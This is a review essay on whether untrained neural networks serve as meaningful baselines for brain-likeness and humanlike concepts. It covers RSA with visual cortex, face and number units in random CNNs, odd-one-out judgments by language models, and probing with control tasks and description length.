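The results in people suggest that untrained networks come closest to trained ones in early visual cortex. Nils Leutenegger, an independent researcher, examined V1 in a series of 2026 papers. He first reported that an untrained network beats a trained one there, but later traced most of that advantage to how he had processed the data.

In the April paper, Leutenegger used a small network with three convolutional layers. He trained it on 8,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, each 32 pixels wide, with backpropagation (the standard training method) or one of three rules meant to be more like learning in the brain. He compared the network's first layer with V1 in three people who had viewed 720 photographs of objects. The trained network classified 75 percent of test images correctly and the untrained one 10 percent, which is no better than guessing.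 But in RSA with V1, the untrained network scored 0.053 and the one trained with backpropagation scored 0.022. Networks trained with the other three rules also scored lower than the untrained one.

All these scores are small, but so is the agreement between people. The lower bound of the noise ceiling was 0.051, so the untrained network had reached it. (Two of the three participants saw the photographs in the same order, and slow drifts in the scanner can make their data agree for that reason alone. Leutenegger dealt with this by leaving out the 19 percent of pairs whose two photographs appeared in the same run.)

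Leutenegger had compared the network with the brain using photographs 224 pixels wide, as is common in such studies, although the network had trained on images 32 pixels wide. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, 2026) varies the width of the photographs without changing the network's weights.

| Network | 32 pixels | 224 pixels |
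|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.045 | 0.053 |
| Trained with backpropagation | 0.046 | 0.023 |
| Increment | +0.001 | −0.030 |

At the training resolution, the two networks do equally well. The untrained network's lead appears mainly because the trained network gets worse as the images get larger.

Leutenegger shrank the photographs to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, which adds no detail, and the untrained network still led by 0.035 at 224 pixels. The effect therefore didn't come from extra detail in the larger images. A mismatch with the training resolution didn't fully explain it either, because two larger networks trained at 224 pixels also matched V1 best at low resolution.

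As a control, Leutenegger reduced each photograph to its average brightness and used the difference in brightness as the distance between two photographs. This scored 0.054, the same as the untrained network. When he statistically controlled for brightness, the untrained network's score fell by half. An untrained network that reaches the noise ceiling may therefore represent little about the images beyond their average brightness.

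### How a shared response profile can favour an untrained network

Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention*, found a better explanation and largely withdrew the earlier claim. The new explanation involves centring, or subtracting each voxel's average response before comparing images.

Some voxels respond more strongly than others to almost every picture, for example because they lie near a large blood vessel. The responses to all images therefore share a profile across voxels. Let $p$ be this profile, scaled to length 1 and with its mean across voxels removed. The response to image $i$ is then roughly

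$$x_i = a_i\,p + s_i ,$$

where $a_i$ is how strongly the image drives the shared profile and $s_i$ is the part specific to that image. Suppose, for simplicity, that the specific parts all have length $\sigma$ and are uncorrelated with one another and with $p$. The correlation between two response patterns is then

$$r_{ij} = g_i\,g_j, \qquad g_i = \frac{a_i}{\sqrt{a_i^2 + \sigma^2}} .$$

The usual RSA distance, $1 - r_{ij}$, then depends only on how strongly each of the two images drives the shared profile. When $g_i$ and $g_j$ are close to 1, the distance is approximately $2 - g_i - g_j$, the formula Leutenegger uses for this amplitude effect.

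Take two high-contrast photographs with $a = 3$, two low-contrast ones with $a = 1$, and $\sigma = 1$. Centring subtracts the average amplitude of 2, which leaves $+1$ for the high-contrast photographs and $-1$ for the low-contrast ones. (This ignores the small average of the specific parts.) These are the distances before and after:

| Pair of photographs | Not centred | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| Both high-contrast | 0.10 | 0.50 |
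| One high, one low | 0.33 | 1.50 |
| Both low-contrast | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Without centring, the two low-contrast photographs are the least similar pair. After centring, they are exactly as similar as the two high-contrast ones, and the mixed pairs are the least similar. Centring keeps the information about contrast but changes the order of the distances, and rank-based RSA uses only that order.

The same thing happens in a network. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the units have different average responses and the representations of all images share a profile. If neither the brain data nor the network's responses are centred, both sets of distances can follow the amplitude pattern, which raises the network's RSA score.

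Leutenegger tested this explanation on a second dataset, the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people viewed natural scenes. He predicted in writing, before downloading the unnormalized responses, that these responses would favour the untrained network. The table gives the increment in V1 for several ways of normalizing each voxel, using single presentations of each image and without centring the network's units.

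| Normalization of brain responses | 720 object photographs, three people | Natural scenes, eight people |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.100 | −0.116 |
| Over the whole experiment | −0.030 | +0.012 |
| Within each scanning session | −0.005 | +0.012 |

The prediction held in all eight people. The untrained network led by 0.116 with unnormalized responses and fell behind once Leutenegger normalized them.

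Normalizing over the whole experiment was not enough for the object photographs because he had picked all 720 from a single one of the 12 scanning sessions, and each session has its own average pattern. Subtracting the average over all 12 sessions therefore left a profile common to all 720 responses. The natural scenes were spread over 30 sessions, so they didn't have this problem. Normalizing over a whole experiment can thus seem sensible and still leave an advantage for untrained networks that normalizing within each session would nearly remove.

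The untrained network did not match the amplitude of the brain's responses any better than the trained one did. In the natural scenes data, response amplitude in V1 correlated with response amplitude in each network at about 0.19. But amplitude accounted for more of the untrained network's distances, which correlated with the amplitude formula at 0.56, compared with 0.21 for the trained network and 0.88 for the unnormalized brain data. When Leutenegger removed the amplitude pattern from both the brain's distances and the networks', the untrained network went from leading the trained one by 0.116 to trailing it by 0.009.

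Centring the network's units has a similar effect. With the object photographs at 224 pixels, the untrained network led by 0.030 when Leutenegger left the units unchanged, but trailed by 0.011 when he standardized each unit to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the photographs. Standardizing also removed nearly all of the dependence on image size, though some remained in five larger networks trained on ImageNet.

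### Batch normalization and the meaning of "untrained"

Batch-normalization layers in a new network store a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so they leave their input almost unchanged. In a trained network, the stored values come from activations during training. Comparing the two networks therefore mixes the effect of learned filters with the effect of normalization.

To separate these effects, Leutenegger ran images through the untrained network so that it collected averages without changing any filter. In his August paper, he used the same image size as in the comparison with the brain, and the untrained network kept most of its lead. In his November paper, he used CIFAR-10 images at 32 pixels instead. In the one participant for whom he reports this comparison, the RSA scores of the two untrained versions differed by 0.047, which is more than the ordinary untrained network's lead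 of 0.028 over the trained one in the same test.

Both versions had random filters, so the choice of stored averages alone can determine whether "the untrained network" beats the trained one in RSA. Standardizing each unit reduced the difference between the two versions to only 0.002. The two untrained versions of GPT-2 posed the same problem for language. Truzzi and Cusack's DeepCluster design, which Leutenegger didn't test, also uses batch normalization, and they also used RSA, so their comparison would be worth repeating with centred responses.

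### What a regression shows instead

An encoding model avoids the centring problem. The shared profile adds the same constant to a voxel's response to every image, and the regression's intercept absorbs that constant. The constant also does not affect the score, which is a correlation over images.

Leutenegger had written down a plan for a ridge regression before running it. He divided each first-layer map into a grid and averaged the activity within each cell, so that a finer grid keeps more information about where things are in the image. The trained network did better in both datasets and with every grid:

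| Grid | Increment, object photographs | Increment, natural scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | +0.021 | +0.017 |
| 2 × 2 | +0.035 | not tested |
| 4 × 4 | +0.043 | +0.054 |
| 8 × 8 | +0.045 | +0.070 |

With every grid, all five seeds agreed for the object photographs, and all eight people agreed for the natural scenes. The increment grows with finer grids, so averaging over the whole image, as the RSA comparisons did, loses some of what training adds in the first layer. Image size made no difference in the regression. With a 1 × 1 grid, the increment was 0.026 at both 32 and 224 pixels for the two participants whose data were reliable enough.

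Chance is below zero in the analysis of the object photographs, so the raw scores look worse than they are. With shuffled images, the trained network scored about −0.075. A regression with no useful signal predicts roughly the average response to the images it was fitted on. If responses to the held-out images are above the overall average, the average for the remaining images is slightly below it, so the prediction is below the overall average when it should be above.

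Even in the original data, RSA favoured the untrained network in only some analyses. Leutenegger tried 28 combinations of distance measure and normalization on the object photographs. The untrained network was clearly ahead in 5 and clearly behind in 9, and the other 14 were inconclusive. With the natural scenes and their standard normalization, it was clearly behind in 13 and ahead in none. A study that reports just one of these analyses can therefore find almost any increment in V1, especially with only three participants.

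One advantage of the untrained network remains unexplained. With Euclidean distance, the network led by 0.023 on the object photographs in all three people. Centring can't explain this, because subtracting the same pattern from two responses does not change the distance between them. The advantage did not recur with the natural scenes.

### A baseline of brightness and contrast

The trained network scores higher in the regression, but this does not show that it represents V1 well. Leutenegger also fitted the regression to two simple maps of each photograph, one of brightness and one of local contrast in windows of 9 × 9 pixels. With a 4 × 4 grid, the maps give 32 features, while each network has 512. The table shows the correlations for that grid. The untrained score for the object photographs is calculated from the reported difference.

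| Model | Object photographs | Natural scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.043 | 0.342 |
| Trained network | 0.086 | 0.395 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.106 | 0.417 |

The two simple maps predicted V1 better than every version of the network, with every grid and in both datasets. For the natural scenes, the untrained network reached 87 percent of the trained network's correlation, or 75 percent of its explained variance. The gain from training is reliable, but the trained network still predicts V1 less well than the brightness and contrast of 16 parts of the picture. Training may have raised the score simply because the learned filters keep this information in a form the regression can use more easily.

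Fitting the network together with brightness and contrast can test whether the network adds anything to them. When Leutenegger did this for the object photographs, the combined model with the trained network scored 0.090, lower than the 0.106 for brightness and contrast alone. This comparison is probably misleading, because a single ridge penalty may suit the 32 simple features but not the 512 network features. With separate penalties, the combined model still did slightly worse than the simple features in some cases, and he decided not to interpret the result. It is therefore unknown how much the network and the simple maps have in common.

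Training helps more clearly in object-selective regions, and simple features do less well there. One such region, the lateral occipital complex (LOC), responds more strongly to objects than to other images. For the object photographs, the trained network matched LOC better than the untrained one did under every combination of distance and normalization, although many of the differences were too small to be certain. For the natural scenes, Leutenegger defined a similar region himself, and the trained network matched it better in all eight people, in both RSA and the regression. Brightness and contrast predicted this region less well than either network did.

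This evidence comes from one researcher, who worked mainly with the first layer of a small network. He had not publicly registered his plan for the regression and had already seen some of the results. Of the 88 predictions he wrote down in the November paper, 24 turned out wrong, but he reports all of them, corrected his own headline claim and tested the correction on new data. He also ran the RSA comparison on six larger networks with the natural scenes, and all six matched V1 better when trained. He didn't use the larger networks in the regression, so his work doesn't show that two simple maps beat large trained networks in V1.

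Leutenegger's work also does not refute the results of Kazemian and colleagues, because he did not test their very wide networks and they used a regression, which the shared profile does not affect. His work does suggest using brightness and contrast maps as a baseline for their experiment. If the maps scored nearly as well as the wide random networks in early visual cortex, the untrained score there would mostly reflect simple properties of the photographs. The maps are less likely to come close in higher regions, given how they performed in object-selective cortex, so if the networks outperformed them in IT, that would be much better evidence that random convolutional architecture supplies brain-like structure.

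## Face units, number units and object similarity judgments

Some claims about humanlike concepts rest on single units that respond to one kind of thing, such as faces, or to a specific number of things. Others rest on a model's answers about which objects are alike. An untrained network is a useful baseline for claims about single units but almost useless for claims about a model's answers.

### Face units in an untrained AlexNet

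Monkeys have neurons that respond more strongly to faces than to other things, and neuroscientists disagree about whether these neurons need visual experience to develop. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, looked for similar units in an AlexNet with random weights. They used 200 greyscale images from each of six classes (faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs), matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded more strongly to faces than to every other class, with p below 0.001 and no correction for the number of units tested.

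In the last convolutional layer, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units (0.58 percent) passed. The first two layers had almost none. The number of passing units hardly changed when the team varied the spread of the starting weights from 5 to 200 percent of the standard value.

Baek and colleagues then found that the face units responded no more to scrambled faces or texforms than to ordinary objects. Texforms keep the texture of a face but destroy its layout, and they are the better control because the team had already used scrambled faces to select the units. The units also responded more to faces than to objects in four sets of face images that the team had not used for selection. A classifier that used only 465 face units detected faces about as well as one that used all 43,264 units, and much better than one that used 465 unselective units.

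Multiple testing explains the active voxels in the dead salmon, but it does not explain these units. If no unit's responses depended on the class, about 22 of the 43,264 units would pass a comparison between faces and one other class by chance, and fewer would pass all five comparisons.

But screening thousands of random units can find face units even if nothing in the network is specific to faces. Each unit computes a random function of the image, so its average response differs at least slightly from class to class. With more images, smaller differences become statistically significant. With unlimited images, nearly every unit would be selective for some class, and with six classes, each class would have a sixth of the units on average. The 0.58 percent figure therefore depends on the number of images and is a poor measure of how well the network distinguishes faces.

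Testing on new images answers part of this objection. A unit selected because of noise would lose its preference on new faces, and these units kept theirs. However, the new faces have the same layout as the old ones, with dark eyes above a mouth in a lighter oval. A unit that responds to this arrangement of light and dark, whether or not it belongs to a face, would also pass the test. A harder test would use objects in which people see a face, an illusion called pareidolia. *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks* (Gupta and Dobs, 2025) used such images to compare people with networks trained on different combinations of face and object tasks. The same images would be a good test of the untrained face units.

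### Horns and toilets

These networks have units selective for other objects as well as faces. Among the units that Baek and colleagues analysed in detail, 465 were selective for faces and 772 for horns. The team also tested the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found selective units for 39 of them. These tended to be classes whose images already formed a tight cluster in the network's activity (r = 0.59 between cluster tightness and number of units). The researchers conclude that simple, consistent shapes produce selective units and that faces are one such shape.

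A follow-up, *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Cheon, Baek and Paik, 2022), used computer-generated images of nine household objects. Untrained networks averaged 565 units selective for toilets, 339 for sofas and 294 for monitors. The other six objects, which included beds, chairs and tables, averaged only 32.

The toilet units kept their preference as the toilet rotated through about 105 degrees. The raw images stayed similar, pixel by pixel, over a narrower range, so Cheon and colleagues conclude that random networks have some built-in tolerance to changes of viewpoint. That is probably right, but pixel similarity is a weak control because pooling makes even random filters tolerant of small shifts. Comparing the units with a simple map of local contrast would show how much of the tolerance is specific to objects.

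Baek and colleagues suggest that random wiring could give a young animal's brain a rough preference for faces, which experience then refines. Their networks show that this is possible. But random wiring would produce neurons that prefer toilets just as easily, so it can't explain why face neurons gather in the same regions in every monkey. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that genes may determine where face neurons gather.

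### What training does to face units

Baek and colleagues also trained the network on three versions of ImageNet: one with 500 classes that contained no recognizable faces, the original, and one with an added class of faces.

| Network | Face units | Selectivity compared with untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4,267 | – |
| Trained without faces | 2,452 | lower |
| Trained on original ImageNet | 3,561 | lower |
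| Trained with a face class | 3,585 | higher |

Training reduced the number of face units in every case, even when faces were one of the training classes, so counting face units alone would make the untrained network seem the most humanlike. But the network trained with a face class detected faces better than the untrained one, using fewer and more selective units. The network trained without faces detected them worse, which resembles findings in monkeys raised without seeing faces.

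Standard ImageNet training lowered both the number of face units and their average selectivity. Many photographs in the original ImageNet contain faces, but the dataset has no face label, so distinguishing faces from other things does little to improve the network's performance in training. Whether training increases face selectivity therefore depends on the task the network learns.

### Number units and the number of test images

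People and many animals can estimate how many things they see without counting, and monkeys have neurons that respond most to a particular number. In 2019 Nasr and colleagues reported similar units in a network trained only to recognize objects. In 2021 Kim, Jang and colleagues found such units in an untrained network. *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021), an account from the team's university, KAIST, reports that these units were enough for a network to judge which of two images had more dots, even when the total area or size of the dots pointed to the wrong answer.

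The team traced the number units to simpler units in earlier layers, whose responses only rise or only fall as dots are added. A unit that combines both kinds can respond most to an intermediate number. For example, if one unit's responses to 1, 4 and 16 dots are 0, 6 and 8, and another's are 8, 7 and 0, a unit that adds them gives 8, 13 and 8, so it responds most to four dots. Random weights will produce many such sums. The earlier units need not represent number either, since adding dots usually also adds edges and changes the overall brightness.

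Zhang and Wu (2020) had already challenged the 2019 result in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*. Nasr and colleagues had tested 37,632 units with 336 images, which showed 16 different numbers of dots in three styles that varied the dots' size, density and shape. They counted a unit as number-selective if the number of dots significantly affected its response (p < 0.01) but the style, and the interaction between style and number, did not. Zhang and Wu repeated the test with more images and with an untrained network. Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025) later ran a similar test with images of everyday objects in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*.

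| Network | Test images | Number-selective units |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on objects | 336 dot images | 9.6% |
| Untrained | 336 dot images | 12.8% |
| Trained on objects | 960 dot images | about 2% |
| Trained on objects | 3,840 dot images | 0% |
| Trained on number | 4,800 dot images | about 60% |
| Trained on objects | 16,000 images of everyday objects | 0.39% |
| Trained on number | 16,000 images of everyday objects | 0.05% |

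The share of number units in the untrained network also fell rapidly as Zhang and Wu added images. They conclude that the number units were an artefact of testing so many units with too few images. That explanation isn't quite right, because a unit whose response doesn't depend on number has a 1 percent chance of passing the test for an effect of number, however many images there are. False positives therefore can't produce shares of 9.6 or 12.8 percent, and they wouldn't vanish as the sample grows.

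The likely reason for the fall is that the criterion also requires style to have no significant effect. With few images, a unit that responds to both number and dot size can pass because the test is too weak to detect the effect of size. With more images, the test detects that effect and the unit fails, even though it does respond to number.

Adding images therefore increases the number of face units but reduces the number of number units. Both definitions require significant differences, but the definition of a number unit also requires that another difference not be significant. The percentage of either kind of unit is meaningful only in comparison with another network tested on the same images, and the untrained network provides that comparison. On the original 336 images, the untrained network had more number units than the trained one, so the trained network's number units were no evidence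 that learning to recognize objects produces a sense of number.

Zhang and Wu also found that the untrained units had response curves much like those of monkey neurons, with a peak at one number and a gradual decline on either side. The peak follows from the method, which groups units by the number they respond to most and then averages their curves. The method doesn't guarantee a gradual decline, but that could arise simply because a picture of six dots looks more like a picture of eight than a picture of thirty.

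Other details match the brain less well. In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, a third of the number units in an untrained network responded most to an image with no dots. The units' preferred numbers were concentrated at the extremes of the range, while those of real neurons are spread more evenly over the middle. This would be expected if many of the untrained units simply respond more strongly, or more weakly, as the amount in the picture increases.

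Dot patterns may also make the task too easy. In *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity*, Chapalain, Thirion and Eger (2024) used realistic synthetic scenes in which the objects and the background varied. Networks trained to recognize objects carried information about number that held across objects and scenes. Untrained networks failed to discriminate numbers and seemed to represent simple visual statistics of the scene. This is the best evidence against a sense of number in random weights, because number is harder to confuse with those statistics in these scenes than in dot patterns.

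### Selective units and the ability to tell numbers apart

In *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023) followed number units through training. They started with a network that could already recognize objects and taught it to name the number of dots in an image, from one to nine. Accuracy rose from 13.1 percent, close to chance, to 99.6 percent.

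Few of the original number units kept their preferred number. In the last of the network's four main layers, only 2.9 percent did, while 80 percent lost their selectivity and 17 percent switched to another number. When Mistry and colleagues disabled the units that had kept their preferred number, accuracy did not fall. When they instead disabled all the other units in that layer, it fell sharply. So what the network learned did not depend on the number units present at the start. The network had already been trained on objects, so this experiment doesn't show what happens to number units in random weights, though there is little reason to expect those to be more stable.

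The results of Brandes and colleagues cast doubt on the practice of counting number-selective units. Their number-trained network had 19 such units out of 37,632, the fewest of the three networks they trained, while the network trained only on objects had 147. Yet the number-trained network could name the number of objects reasonably well, scoring 0.57 on a measure similar to accuracy, on which guessing would give about 0.06. The object-trained network did poorly. Brandes and colleagues suggest that the number-trained network represents number in patterns across many units. They also point out that when Chapalain and colleagues left out the number-selective units of an object-trained network, number became easier to read from the remaining activity.

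A more direct test of humanlike number concepts is how the network arranges numbers. People find it harder to compare two numbers the closer their ratio is to one, so 8 and 9 are harder to compare than 1 and 2. Wang and Varma (2026), in *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts*, trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and measured how well this ratio explained the similarity between its representations of different numbers. The ratio explained 14 percent of the variance after one pass through 1.28 million photographs, 80 percent after 10 passes, and 90 percent after 90. The network was already trained by the end of the first pass, so the 14 percent is not an untrained baseline, but unless that pass lowered the score, training produced nearly all of this humanlike arrangement.

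### Odd-one-out judgments by language models

The largest recent study of humanlike object concepts uses models' answers rather than their units. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, Du, Fu and colleagues collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments about 1,854 objects from language models, some of which also accept images. For each judgment, a model picked which of three objects was least like the other two.

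There are about 1.06 billion ways to choose three out of 1,854 objects, so the judgments cover less than half a percent of them. Researchers fill in the rest by fitting a list of numbers $x_i$ to each object, such that similar objects get similar lists. In the usual method, the probability that $k$ is the odd one out among $i$, $j$ and $k$ is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i\cdot x_j} + e^{x_i\cdot x_k} + e^{x_j\cdot x_k}} .$$

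If the product is 3 for dog and wolf, and 1 for hammer with either animal, the probability of picking the hammer is 20.1/25.5, or 79 percent.

Du and colleagues ended up describing each object with 66 numbers, one for each dimension. The dimensions were mostly interpretable, and they grouped objects by meaning much as people do. They also matched activity in brain regions that respond to bodies, scenes and faces. Xinhua (2025), China's state news agency, reported that models that accept images agreed with human choices more closely than text-only models did. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of objects share fundamental similarities with people's but are not identical to them.

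A language model with random weights can't serve as a baseline for this result. Its answers have nothing to do with the objects, so it will agree with people about a third of the time, which is the chance rate. The difference between its score and the trained model's is then the trained model's whole advantage over chance. That advantage comes from learning to read English and follow the instruction, as well as from whatever the model learned about objects such as dogs and hammers.

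A good baseline can succeed for uninteresting reasons but lacks the property claimed. An untrained vision network is useful when researchers compare its activity with the brain because it passes on the visual similarity of the photographs. An untrained language model that has to answer a question cannot succeed for any reason. (Untrained vision networks have a similar problem with behaviour, since they hardly match human errors in object recognition.)

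Only training can give a model the information that a dog is more like a wolf than a hammer, so the learning claim is not in doubt here. It is unclear whether the model learned anything beyond simpler regularities that would produce the same judgments. The study's abstract mentions no baseline that would settle this, but several are possible.

### Baselines for similarity judgments

Researchers can compare a network's activations directly instead of asking it a question. Wang and Varma did this in a test of geometric concepts, in which one of six images differs from the rest. They computed the similarity between the network's representations of every pair of images and took the image least similar to the others as the network's choice. This works for any network, trained or not. The 2026 study of universal dimensions in vision models also predicted human odd-one-out choices from both trained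 and untrained networks without requiring answers in words.

People often disagree about which object is the odd one out, so scores on this task need a ceiling. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* puts the ceiling at 66.7 percent for THINGS, the collection that contains the 1,854 objects. The dimensions shared among untrained networks covered about 6 percent of the distance from chance to this ceiling, and those that recur across trained networks covered about 31 percent. A model fitted to human judgments reached 61.7 percent accuracy, or 85 percent of the distance.

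An untrained language model's token vectors are random, so for object names the direct comparison would mostly reveal shared spelling. "Baseball bat" and "baseball glove" share a token and would look similar, but "dog" would be no closer to "wolf" than to "hammer". This baseline can catch some accidental matches, but it would score close to chance on most sets of three.

Word co-occurrence vectors are a much harder baseline to beat. They represent each word by the words that tend to appear near it, so "dog" and "wolf" get similar vectors without any model of what the animals are like. If these vectors matched people's similarity judgments as well as a large language model did, the language model's match would not be evidence that it had learned a richer concept. The vectors are also learned from text, so the comparison tests what kind of learning the result requires.

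The same baseline would help with other studies of what models learn from text. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that a language model's representations of concepts predict human judgments and align with brain activity, and concludes that important parts of human concepts can be learned from predicting text alone. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT models to rate the similarity of sensory stimuli and recovered known structures such as the colour wheel. They treat their results as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains. That conclusion holds even if co-occurrence vectors do equally well, since co-occurrence is part of language. The claim that prediction produces humanlike concepts needs the comparison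 more, because simple co-occurrence counts might produce the same results.

The match would still mean something if co-occurrence vectors also succeeded, because people acquire some conceptual knowledge from the way words occur together, as Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) note in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*. A model that relied on co-occurrence would resemble people in that part of their knowledge and differ in the part that comes from the senses. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) found a similar pattern when it compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with human ratings of 4,442 words. Both models matched people well on properties such as emotion but less well on sensory and motor ones. This uneven profile is informative even without an untrained network, because the model answers all the questions in the same way and still does better on some.

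For models that accept images, researchers can give the same model the object's name without the picture. If its choices stay the same, the pictures contributed nothing to the model's agreement with people's choices. Comparing a text-only model with one that accepts images is a weaker test, because the two usually also differ in size and training data.

Shuffling the object labels is the easiest control to run. Researchers randomly reassign the model's 1,854 lists of numbers to the wrong objects and measure the match with people again. But any model that can separate animals from tools will beat this control. A stricter version shuffles labels only within broad categories, so a dog could swap with a duck but not with a drill. If the match hardly drops, the model's agreement with people comes from the broad categories and not from finer distinctions.

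Broad categories could account for much of the agreement. If the objects fell into ten categories of equal size, exactly two objects would share a category in 27 percent of random sets of three. If people always picked the third object in those cases, a model that knew only the categories and otherwise guessed would be right 51 percent of the time (0.27 + 0.73/3). People are less consistent than that, so the real figure would be lower, but 51 percent is more than half the distance from chance to the ceiling.

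The brain comparison has the same weakness. The regions that Du and colleagues highlight are known to respond to broad categories, such as faces or places, so a few category labels might predict much of their activity. Putting those labels in the same regression as the 66 dimensions would show how much the dimensions add.

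## What probes read from untrained networks

In 2018 two studies fitted probes to untrained networks, which did nearly as well as trained ones on several properties of language.

*What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) tested encoders, which turn a sentence into a single vector. A probe identified the tense of a sentence with 89.2 percent accuracy from the vectors of an untrained LSTM encoder, and with 89.5 to 90.5 percent accuracy from those of encoders with the same design trained to translate. When the probe had to name a word that the sentence contained, its accuracy was 88.8 percent with the untrained encoder and at most 58.3 percent with the translation encoders.

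These encoders were only partly untrained, because they received word vectors that another model had learned from text. Averaging those vectors, without an encoder, gave 89.1 percent on tense. The random layers did seem to help detect sentences in which the researchers had swapped one word for another. On this task, guessing gives 50 percent, the average scored 54.2 percent, and the untrained LSTM scored 73.3 percent. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the architecture has some useful bias. However, seven of the eight versions of this LSTM scored between 73.2 and 73.6 percent, although their training ranged from parsing to none. Such close agreement could also mean that the test sentences contain a shortcut that every version preserves.

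*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) used an untrained LSTM whose word vectors were also random. The probe assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. Zhang and Bowman also reduced the number of labelled sentences used to fit it from about 40,000 to about 400. The word-only baseline gives each word its most frequent tag.

| Share of probe data | Word only | Untrained LSTM | Best trained LSTM |
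|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |

The increment is only 3.2 percentage points with all the data, but 20.3 points with 1 percent of it, where the untrained network does worse than the word-only baseline. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorizing which combinations of neighbouring words go with which tag, which takes many examples. To check, they fitted probes to identify a neighbouring word from the activity at a given word. These probes were more accurate on the untrained network than on any trained one, so the untrained network had preserved the words better, while training had made grammar easier to read.

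### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring directly how much a probe can memorize. A control task uses the same sentences and the same set of labels as the real task, but assigns each distinct word a label at random. Suppose the draw makes "dog" an adverb and "runs" a preposition. Every "dog" in the data then counts as an adverb, whatever the sentence. Knowing grammar doesn't help, so the probe has to identify each word and memorize its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

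$$\text{selectivity} = \text{Acc}_{\text{real task}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{control task}}.$$

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model with two LSTM layers. On its first layer, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2 percent accuracy and learned the control task with 71.2 percent, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 percent on parts of speech and 92.8 percent on the control, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on parts of speech but could memorize far more. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered part-of-speech accuracy by only 0.1 points.

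They also probed an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's trained word vectors. The table gives results for the linear probe, with control accuracy calculated from the other two columns.

| Activity probed | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

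Training seems to have added almost nothing to the second layer if we look only at accuracy. But the probe is worse at identifying individual words there, and still gets their parts of speech right. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe must be using something the layer learned. This is plausible, but a layer could also blur the difference between "dog" and "cat" while preserving the fact that both are usually nouns, which was already in the word vectors.

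*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that the network genuinely encodes the property. But high selectivity doesn't show that the layers under study learned the property, since the untrained LSTM has a selectivity of 20.6. A control task changes only the labels, so even when selectivity is high, a claim about learning still needs an untrained baseline, which tests the original labels on an untrained network.

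Control accuracy also depends on the network, because a network that preserves word identity makes the control task easier for any probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe reached 74.48 percent accuracy on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. Under the usual interpretation, this small gap would make it the least selective probe in the study, which contradicted the paper's other evidence. The paper therefore questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task.

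The random labels should follow whatever shortcut the probe could exploit, which may not be word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting a piece of activity from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The study therefore shuffled the labels among pieces of activity from the same position. All 50 probes still beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

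### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needed far more examples or a much larger set of weights. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) includes these requirements in the score. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the network's activity for $n$ words, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. With $K$ equally likely labels and no probe, this takes $n\log_2 K$ bits. If both have a probe that assigns probability $p$ to the correct label, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits.

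Bob doesn't have the probe at first, so he has to learn it. In the online code, Alice sends a first block of $t_1$ labels without a probe. Both then fit the same probe to that block and use it to encode the next one, refit it on everything sent so far, and continue. The total length is

$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\bigl(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\bigr),$$

where $x$ is the activity, $y$ the labels, $S$ the number of blocks and $\theta_i$ the probe fitted to the first $t_i$ labels.

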